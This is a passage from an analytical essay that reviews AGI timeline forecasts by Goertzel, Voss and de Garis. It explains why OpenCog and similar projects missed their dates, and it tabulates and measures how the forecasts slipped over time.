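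The catch-22 therefore explains well why progress was slow after 2008. It explains less well why the December 2005 forecast missed, because the company spent its first seven years mainly on research. In the April 2005 job notice, the company had already promised commercial products that would run on the engine without narrowing it. Voss had therefore planned to sell products, but he had not allowed for how selling them would slow progress.

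His account of the remaining work has also changed very little. The staff and dates he had in mind in 2005 implied 60 to 180 person-years. About twenty years later, he again considers the project past the research stage and wants about 50 people to join his team of 12 for 18 to 24 months, which makes 93 to 124 person-years. A shortage of staff can explain why the work takes longer than expected, but the amount left should still fall as people do it.

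OpenCog had a similar problem, but without Voss's income. In a status update from about 2010, preserved by Open Hub, the project reported that some of the main developers had to spend time on other work, and it asked for donations. Companies later used the AtomSpace in commercial products, but its developers complained that these projects did not pay the bills.

### "The right approach" and enough funding

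Voss gave a more general explanation in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), written with Mlađan Jovanović of Singidunum University in Belgrade. They suggest, as a short answer, that no project has had both the right theory and enough money.

It is hard to imagine evidence against this explanation, because any failure can be blamed on a lack of money or, if the project was well funded, on the wrong theory. It can only be tested if someone states the theory and the sum needed in advance, and then gets the money. It also does not excuse Voss's unconditional forecast of 2005, since he believed at the time that he had the right theory.

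Their longer answer includes more claims an outsider can check. They argue that very few AI researchers work directly on AGI, and they propose recognising those who do by whether their work is a clearly identified step in a detailed plan for achieving it. OpenCog was one of the few serious projects by this measure, because its developers had published a plan with dates. It still failed, so having such a plan is not enough to achieve AGI.

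Voss and Jovanović also blame incentives. Academics need publications, companies need impressive demonstrations, and both pursue higher scores on existing tests. An early general system would do badly on those tests, they argue, because specialised programs can prepare for them. This is reasonable, since a person with broad talents may lose at chess to someone who has studied only chess. But it makes progress harder for investors to judge, because a promising early AGI and a failed project could both get low scores. The best evidence would be how quickly a system improves on tasks that are new to it and its makers.

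### Telescopes, toy problems and faster machines

De Garis seems never to have published a full account of why his billion-neuron brain did not appear. The closest he came was saying in early 2000 that combining modules was his biggest challenge. His project tested one popular explanation, that the computers were too slow. The CAM-Brain Machine could evolve single modules as fast as he wanted, but he still had the problem of getting them to work together.

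In a January 2019 blog post about the state of AGI and OpenCog, Vepstas blamed a lack of equipment. He compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone can enjoy the sky with binoculars but important discoveries take something like the Hubble Space Telescope. Language models have improved enormously as their makers used more computing power, which partly supports his explanation. But astronomers knew before launching Hubble that a large mirror above the atmosphere would give sharper pictures, while OpenCog's developers had no comparable grounds for predicting what a larger OpenCog would do.

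Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, answered the post with a list of OpenCog's failings. DeSTIN, the vision system, and MOSES, which evolved programs, had never run on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems. The language software relied on rules, so it was brittle, struggled with ambiguous sentences and could not learn effectively from ordinary text. The AtomSpace scaled poorly across several computers and had never tied the components together. There was no knowledge base, and investors and developers had lost interest.

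Vepstas agreed with the post in general terms. The person who questioned Goertzel in 2021 repeated much of the same list, and Goertzel objected to parts of it. He said it left out PLN, the reasoning engine, which he considered probably the most critical component. He added that the AtomSpace did combine different kinds of AI and had gone much further in biomedical work than in language. He also rejected the idea that systems built on logic cannot learn. His corrections to the description of OpenCog are fair, but they do not show that it could do what was promised in the roadmap.

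The hardware complaint is weaker than it looks, at least for vision. The questioner estimated that human vision takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The two graphics cards that trained the Toronto network could together do about 3 × 10¹², roughly a three-hundredth of that. Recognising objects in photographs is only part of seeing, but it was most of what OpenCog needed from DeSTIN in 2012. The Toronto group had a better method for the task and more than a million labelled photographs. With more money, OpenCog could have bought the same cards, but it would also have needed to choose the same method.

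The missing knowledge base is a more serious problem. Mahoney pointed out that a person can communicate only about 150 words a minute. At that speed, a teacher talking to a machine eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get through 18 million words a year. Voss says language models use text on the scale of 10 trillion words, which one teacher would need more than 500,000 years to say. Goertzel and Voss both hoped to avoid this problem by building a machine that learns as efficiently as a child. Their schedules depended on that efficiency, and neither had demonstrated it when he gave his dates.

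### The AtomSpace and the grammar problem

More programmers might not have solved the scaling problem Mahoney raised. An AtomSpace too large for one computer has to span several. A computer can fetch an item from its own memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds, but needs about half a millisecond to fetch one from another computer nearby. A chain of a million fetches would take about a tenth of a second on one machine, but about 50 seconds if one fetch in ten had to go to another machine.

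The obvious remedy is to keep related atoms together, but which atoms are related depends on the task. A robot needs "cup" grouped with "table" when serving tea, and with "clay" when answering a question about pottery. In *Distributed Atomspace*, Vepstas (2020) wrote that it was "hard/impossible" to build a good system that would scale without knowing which atoms belonged in a group, but that once somebody knew how to find a group's edges, almost everything else would be easy, or at least something any programmer could do. Funding can pay for people to look for a way to find those edges, but nobody can predict when they will succeed.

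The work on language faced a similar uncertainty. OpenCog's developers were trying to get a program to learn grammar from raw text, starting from rough guesses about how the words in each sentence were connected. Vepstas maintained that, with a large enough sample, the program would arrive at the same grammar even from poor guesses. Goertzel (2019) replied that it was unclear when a text collection of feasible size would be "large enough". This was eight years into the roadmap, under which experience should have been shaping the whole language system five years earlier.

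A critic on the AGI mailing list went further in 2024. He said that OpenCog did have a way to learn language, contrary to Mahoney's claim, but that the team had mistakenly tried to learn a formal grammar, which he considered impossible for human languages. Language models succeeded by predicting words instead. He said he had been telling Vepstas this since 2011. The success of language models shows that a machine can use language well without an explicit grammar. It does not prove that learning one is impossible, but it makes OpenCog's years of work on it look like a poor choice.

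### Why the team started again

By about 2020 a group of OpenCog's developers had decided to rebuild the system almost from scratch, as Hyperon. Goertzel and colleagues say the main reasons were that OpenCog did not scale well and was hard to use. Developers had connected it to Torch, a library for neural networks, but OpenCog ran much more slowly than the networks, especially when those ran on graphics processors, so the networks would lose most of their speed advantage waiting for it. The team also wanted to build in new mathematics for describing how different kinds of memory and learning work together.

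Goertzel (2021), in *AGI Discussion Forum*, put an AtomSpace spread over many computers first in his list of Hyperon's aims. Another major change was the programming language, MeTTa. OpenCog's search tool, the pattern matcher, had gradually acquired the features of a programming language. Hyperon's designers simplified it and moved the programming into MeTTa. They wanted the system to be able to reason about its own programs, and it could run but not reason about programs written in an ordinary language such as Python.

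Goertzel knew that this was risky. After trying to design AI languages in the mid-1990s, he decided that serious researchers should resist the temptation. Too many had expected a better language to make AGI easier, then found 30 years later that they had spent most of their careers on the language. He thinks Hyperon is different because the team had already built prototypes and knew what it needed to write.

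Goertzel denied that starting again was a bad sign, and compared it to Apple's move from Mac OS 9 to OS X. The analogy is only partly convincing, because Apple was replacing a product that millions of people used every day and so knew what the new system had to do. His team had learned a lot about which software was slow or awkward, but had never had a working general intelligence to learn from.

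The rewrite also weakens the claim that money was the main problem. Goertzel conceded that reaching human-level AGI with the old software would have required "a lot of awkward coding/design gymnastics". He added that a better-funded project would have fixed these faults long before. He may be right, but the fixes would have taken time, and none of the roadmap's six periods was set aside for a rewrite. The same thing had happened at Webmind, where programmers had rewritten the core software once and were planning to redesign it again when the company closed.

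### Who could have seen it coming

People will explain any failure afterwards, so an explanation given before the deadline deserves more weight, particularly if it would have led a reader to expect the miss.

| Explanation | First known statement | Deadline in question | Would it have forecast the miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining modules is the hard part | De Garis, 2000 | CAM-Brain, end of 2001 | Yes; he had under two years left and no experience of it |
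| Selling products displaces research | Voss, by 2014 | a2i2, end of 2011 | It came too late |
| Too little money | Goertzel, 2008 | OpenCog, end of 2021 | Yes |
| Paid work takes up the developers' time | Goertzel and his team, about 2010 | OpenCog, end of 2021 | A delay, but not how long |
| The theory may be wrong | The roadmap's developers, 2011 | OpenCog, end of 2021 | Only for a reader who doubted the theory |
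| Computers are too weak, and the AtomSpace scales poorly | Mahoney, 2019 | OpenCog, end of 2021 | Yes, but the early milestones had already failed |

Goertzel had the best information about funding, and that information should have made him doubt the roadmap. If a shortage of money explains the miss, it was also a reason not to publish the date. In the autumn of 2010 he thought that even his team of 33 might need three to eight years to build an artificial toddler. A few months later, OpenCog's developers scheduled one for the end of 2012. Six programmers in Hong Kong could supply 12 person-years by then, about 7% of the 165 he had estimated. Even three times that amount would have been less than a quarter of his estimate.

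The hardware explanation conflicts with his earlier view. In 2010 he was confident he could build a human-level thinking machine with the computing resources already available. A decade later, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?*, he named unsuitable computing infrastructure and funding as the two main obstacles. He may have learned from experience, but that would mean he had underestimated the problem as well as lacked the money to solve it.

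OpenCog's developers had said in advance that a long delay might mean their ideas were wrong or incomplete. The delay came, and the team replaced the software but kept its core theory of mind. Goertzel still adds "if the underlying theory is indeed correct" when he discusses Hyperon's prospects, so he has not ruled out a mistake. But in 2008, when his estimate was three to ten years, he set a tenfold error as the threshold for seriously considering brain scanning, quantum computers or a completely different design. By that standard he need not reconsider before 2038, and perhaps not even then if he counts only the years with adequate funding.

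## How the target dates moved from 2001 to 2026

Goertzel and Voss kept forecasting human-level AI after their early dates had passed, and by 2026 both were predicting it would arrive before 2030. De Garis does not seem to have set a new date since he retired in 2010. In an interview introduced by Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, he describes himself as a former computer science professor who now concentrates on AI, cosmology and the future of civilisation.

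### Goertzel's dates since 2018

In 2018 Goertzel expected human-level AI in five to ten years, or between 2023 and 2028. By July 2020 he had widened the range to between five and twenty years, according to Mind Matters. He thought it "fairly likely" that his own company could reach human-level AI in five to seven years if it raised "reasonable funding" for a project based on Hyperon. He expected progress in deep neural networks to stall fairly soon, and believed that Google and Microsoft were spending their money on "intellectual dead ends".

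Goertzel's ranges became shorter after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In a July interview, SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2023), he gave three to seven years. That November he put the chance of AGI within five years at 60/40, up from 50/50, according to TubeGraph's automated summary of a podcast episode. The Jim Rutt Show dates the episode, *EP 211 Ben Goertzel on Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), to 28 November. The summary could be wrong, but if the figure is right, this is his most useful forecast for scoring because it has both a deadline and a probability.

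Goertzel said at a summit in Panama in 2024 that human-level AI was three to eight years away. He had given Koetsier the same range just before the summit, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*. Al-Sibai reports in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* that he thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible. At another event that year he said three to five years, according to TechRadar.

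In 2026 Goertzel gave somewhat different dates to different audiences. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity, he agreed that 2029 was still a good estimate for human-level AI, but allowed for 2027 or 2032 (Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*). He told Forbes that it was two or three years away, according to Mint's *AI-proof your future with these 3 skills*. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, posted around spring, he wrote that it could come "as soon as 12-18 months from now", but could easily take 36 to 48 months.

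These ranges overlap, so he was not contradicting himself. But he put the earliest date first in the post, which was an appeal for investors and senior staff. OpenBGI, the organisation he was recruiting for, is meant to deploy the first human-level AGI, and he said he had not yet finished building it.

His estimate of how soon superhuman AI would follow human-level AI has hardly changed. In 2020 he expected it to take less than three years. In the 2026 debate he expected a significantly superhuman system within six to twelve months and a vastly superhuman one a year or two after that. He thinks a human-level machine could make its own software 10 to 100 times more efficient just by rewriting it. He allows months instead of a week only because the machine might be cautious about modifying its own mind.

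None of the dates he has forecast since 2018 has passed. He also told Forbes that once human-level AI exists, "the vast majority of human jobs become obsolete" after a period of adoption, which gives a rough way to check his forecasts. This test is close to Nilsson's standard of paid work, but because it allows time for adoption, a forecaster could claim success for years before the jobs had gone.

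### Voss's roadmap

Voss gave fewer dates in these years. Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, lists Voss's "revised" optimism and timeline among the topics of an April interview, but does not give the new date in his notes.

In early 2024, in Bigeye's *Cognitive AI with Peter Voss*, Voss said his technology was still some way from human level, and that his company, Aigo, had launched a project a few months earlier to get it there. In his roadmap, written around the start of 2026, he instead dates the return to pure AGI work to late 2024. Perhaps the project began alongside the call-centre business and became the company's sole focus a year later. If so, the current effort began about a year before the date in the roadmap.

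Voss's goal is clearer than it was in 2005. He wants a system that runs on a single off-the-shelf computer and can learn any cognitive task that a smart, educated remote worker could learn, with no more training material, help or time than the worker would need. An examiner could test this by giving the system and a new employee the same manual and a week to learn the task, then comparing their work.

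The company teaches the system like a child. Voss thinks it has reached the level of a three- or four-year-old, and the company is now working on that of a five-year-old. About half of the staff, whom he calls "AI psychologists", write its lessons and tests. The system should need less teaching as it advances, until it can educate itself to graduate level in science and engineering. Voss says the team checks its progress with both standard cognitive tests and the team's own, but he gives no scores.

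With about 50 more people, he expects to reach adult level in 18 to 24 months. If adulthood means 18, the system must cover 13 years of child development in that time, or one year every six to eight weeks. The team needed just over a year to bring it to its present level. Progress would be faster with more staff and if the system increasingly taught itself. The schedule still depends on the system getting from kindergarten level to a university degree without any new ideas.

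If all 50 employees had joined at the start of 2026, the deadline would fall between the middle of 2027 and the start of 2028. This condition is better than the "sufficient funding" in Voss's earlier forecast because an outsider can count employees. But the 18 to 24 months begin only when the employees join, and Voss was still looking for a partner to help pay them.

### The forecasts on one scale

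The table lists the two men's main forecasts of human-level AI, along with the OpenCog roadmap. Goertzel's "ten years" talk was about a positive Singularity, but it is included because he now remembers its title as a forecast of human-level AGI.

| Forecaster | When said | Target date | Years ahead | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | April 2001 | About 2005 | 4 | New funding, then version 1.0 |
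| Voss | December 2005 | December 2008 to December 2011 | 3–6 | None |
| Voss, for anyone | December 2005 | Before 10 December 2015 | Under 10 | None |
| Goertzel | 2006 | 2016 | 10 | "If we really, really try" |
| Goertzel | 2006 or early 2007 | 2011 or 2012 | 5 | Enough funding, and everything goes right |
| Goertzel, for anyone | 2006 or early 2007 | 2020 | 13–14 | A concerted funding effort |
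| Goertzel | August 2008 or soon after | 2011–2018 | 3–10 | Adequate funding |
| Goertzel | About 2009 | About 2019 | 10 | None strictly, but "especially" if funded |
| Voss | November 2009 or soon after | Late 2019 or 2020 | 10 | "Sufficient funding" |
| OpenCog roadmap | By spring 2011 | 2019–2021 | 8–10 | None for the final date |
| Goertzel | 2011 | About 2023 | 12 | $3 million for the toddler stage |
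| Goertzel | December 2013 | End of 2021 | 8 | $80 million |
| Goertzel | 2018 | 2023–2028 | 5–10 | None known |
| Goertzel, for anyone | July 2020 | 2025–2040 | 5–20 | None |
| Goertzel | July 2020 | 2025–2027 | 5–7 | "Reasonable funding" |
| Goertzel, for anyone | July 2023 | 2026–2030 | 3–7 | None known |
| Goertzel, for anyone | November 2023 | By November 2028 (60% likely) | Up to 5 | None known |
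| Goertzel, for anyone | Early 2024 | 2027–2032 | 3–8 | None |
| Goertzel, for anyone | 2024 | 2027–2029 | 3–5 | None known |
| Goertzel | About spring 2026 | 2027–2030 | 1–4 | None stated |
| Goertzel, for anyone | 2026 | 2029; perhaps 2027 or 2032 | 3 | None |
| Voss | Around the start of 2026 | Mid-2027 to the start of 2028 | 1½–2 | About 50 more staff |

### Slippage

Slippage is the number of years a target date moves later, divided by the number of years between the two forecasts. Three of the dates give a rough estimate of Goertzel's slippage: 2005, 2020 (the middle of the OpenCog roadmap's range) and 2029.

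| Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Target moved by | Time between forecasts | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, said in 2001 | 2020, said around 2010 | 15 years | 9 years | 1.7 |
| 2020, said around 2010 | 2029, said in 2026 | 9 years | 16 years | 0.6 |

A slippage of 1 means the goal stays the same number of years away. Above 1, the goal gets further away, as when Goertzel put human-level AI four years off in 2001 and ten years off around 2010. Between 0 and 1, the date moves later but the goal still gets closer, as it had by 2026, when he put it three years off.

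A forecaster who never changes the date has a slippage of 0. Shane Legg, who once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, is close to 0. Al-Sibai reports that in late 2023 Legg repeated a forecast he had made more than ten years earlier, which gave an even chance of AGI by 2028. Slippage is negative when the date moves earlier. Shapira recalled that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI around 2050 until OpenAI's language models led them to move their estimate to the early 2030s.

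If Goertzel's slippage stayed at 9/16, the target would move to about 2033 before the calendar caught up with it (3 ÷ (1 − 9/16) is about 7 years). I would be wrong to treat that as a forecast, 

because a few interview remarks cannot carry a firm trend. The 2020 interview alone can change the picture. Using midpoints, Goertzel's date moved from 2025 (said in 2018) to 2032 (said in 2020), a slippage of 3.5. It then moved back to 2029 in 2024, a slippage of −0.75. If the 2020 figure is instead the five to seven years he gave for his own company, the two results are 0.5 and 0.75.

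The three dates also describe different things. The first was a hedged hope for one program, the second was a team's schedule, and the third covers work by anyone in the world. Dating the roadmap to 2011 instead of 2010 would lower the first slippage slightly, to 1.5.

Voss's figures follow a similar pattern. His deadline moved from the end of 2011 to the end of 2019 over four years, a slippage of 2, and then to about the end of 2027 over 16 years, a slippage of 0.5. If the starting point is his 2005 forecast for AGI anywhere, the first slippage is 1 instead of 2.

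Conditional forecasts complicate the measure further. Someone who says "two years after I hire 50 people" and never hires them can repeat the forecast every January. The target date then moves one year later each year, a slippage of exactly 1, even though the estimate of the work may be sound.

### Shorter horizons than most forecasters

About a third of the expert predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

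Goertzel and Voss mostly expected human-level AI sooner. By Armstrong and Sotala's midpoint method, none of the forecasts in the table falls in that range, and all but three are for ten years or less. The closest to an exception is Goertzel's range of five to thirty years, which has a midpoint of 17 years. TubeGraph attributes it to an undated podcast episode.

Two of the men kept choosing dates that would arrive during their careers. This does not fit one popular explanation for the cluster, which is that researchers choose dates near enough to make their work sound relevant but too distant to embarrass them while they are still working. The two were also recruiting staff and investors, who might not have joined a project with nothing to show for twenty years.

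Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The idea doesn't fit Goertzel either, since he was in his mid-thirties when he named 2005.

Short horizons have an advantage because experts usually judge better when they find out whether they were right. After their first forecasts, Goertzel and Voss both moved to horizons of about ten years, as one would hope if they were learning from experience. But their latest horizons are as short as their first ones, so the latest ones need a new justification.

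### What the latest dates rest on

Goertzel takes 2029 from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In 2005 Kurzweil plotted the growth of computing power and concluded that by 2029 a desktop or server computer would roughly match a human brain. He assumed software would catch up. Goertzel told Shapira he had agreed with Kurzweil about 2029 at the time. Goertzel's own forecasts from those years gave dates from 2011 to 2020, but most depended on funding, so he may have considered 2029 the likely date and the earlier dates possible if he got funding.

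Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try just hard enough to meet his date. Goertzel answered that the curves already reflected how people invest: they wait until a technology has been shown to work, then invest heavily. By that reasoning, the condition "if we really, really try" was unlikely to hold in 2006, when nobody had shown that the technology worked.

He thinks people began trying in earnest after ChatGPT. Ten years from its release would be late 2032, at the far end of his current range. But most of the effort has gone into large language models, and he does not think they can reach AGI by themselves.

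Kurzweil's prediction was also narrower than Goertzel's version of it. Armstrong and Sotala quote him as predicting that a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation, by 2029. Goertzel considers this a weak test of general intelligence because people are easy to fool. A chatbot could therefore prove Kurzweil right without fulfilling Goertzel's forecast.

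Armstrong and Sotala accept arguments from computing power only if the forecaster can show that no new insights are needed. Goertzel argues that the necessary ideas already exist in AI research and mainly need integrating. Yet in the same debate he said that researchers must improve the fundamental learning algorithms before a network can keep learning without "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old skills as it learns new ones. He says an alternative training method his colleagues are developing handles this better, but he offered no results at the scale AGI would need.

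This problem is central to both men's doubts about language models. Both think a general intelligence must learn while it acts, but a language model's connections stay fixed after training. Goertzel would still use a language model as a "knowledge oracle" within a larger system.

Companies have started to build larger systems of this kind, with the language model at the centre. Goertzel pointed to about 600,000 lines of leaked code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as proof that scale is not enough. The code supports his view that models need other software around them, but not his view that something other than the language model should control the system. A reader of his OpenBGI post added that Claude Code already writes out its steps, runs them and corrects them, much as people work things out on paper.

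Goertzel also claims in the post, without giving data, that progress from scaling has flattened and that ten times the computing power now brings only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected too little. Todd thinks larger training runs still bring gains, as do other methods. Goertzel could be right that some gains come from the surrounding software, but his 2020 prediction that neural networks would stall has not come true.

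His 2029 date therefore rests mainly on the field's progress rather than on his own system, Hyperon. He told Shapira that scaling up language models and integrating several methods would both be consistent with Kurzweil's trend. Hyperon is the basis for his separate claim that his group will be first. Asked whether he would double the speed of all AI research, he said yes, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway".

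Voss bases his date on his theory of intelligence, more than twenty years of developing his own system, and the childlike abilities he reports it has. He sees the success of language models largely as an obstacle, and told Bigeye that big-data methods had "sucked all of the oxygen out of the air". If a large company built human-level AI around a language model in 2029, Goertzel would be right about the date but wrong about the method. Voss would be wrong about what language models can do, but his forecast would still depend on whether he had hired his 50 people and what they had built.
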